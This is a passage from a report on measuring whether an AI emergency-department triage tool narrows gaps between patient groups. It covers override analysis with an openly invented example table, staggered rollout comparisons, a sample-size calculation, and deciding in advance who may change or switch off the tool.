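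- whether the patient went to a fast track or left without treatment
- any death, time-critical treatment or return visit ending in admission within the next few days, including for patients who went home or left
- the version of the tool, because a retrained model may have learned from decisions that the old one influenced.

Analysing the nurse's triage level, the tool's level and the final level separately shows where a gap between patient groups arises. The figures in the table are invented and cover patients who later died or needed time-critical treatment.

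| Share at level 1 or 2 | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone, before launch | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Tool's recommendation | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
| Final level, after launch | 85% | 76% | 9 points |

Following the tool's recommendations would have cut the gap by more than half, but nurses overruled it in ways that favoured group A. A hospital that looked only at final triage levels would miss this and conclude that the tool had done almost nothing to reduce the gap. The remedy would be to examine the overrides rather than replace the model.

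Measuring the tool's effect on waiting times requires a comparison that accounts for other changes. A health system with several EDs can randomize the order in which they start using the tool, then compare those that have started with those that have not. Yale's launches were staggered over almost two years, so some of this comparison may be possible with its existing records.

The numbers of patients required are manageable for the larger groups. Suppose waits have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and group B makes up a quarter of patients. With *N* visits before launch and *N* after, the standard error of the change in the gap is:

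40 × √(2 × (1/0.25 + 1/0.75) / *N*)

The hospital would need about 15,000 visits in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-minute change. Yale's three EDs had more than 80,000 visits, enough to measure the change to within about a minute either way under these assumptions. Yale's data are therefore probably sufficient to test Liebhardt's expectation.

*AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that a model's errors may also vary with patients' age and digital access unless developers test for this. Digital access matters most where patients enter their own symptoms on a screen. Before launch, the hospital should decide how large a gap would make it change the tool or switch it off, and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise managers will be tempted to explain away an awkward result, especially if the tool is saving money.

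No single hospital will have enough visits from the smallest groups. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their records if they all keep them in the same form from the start.
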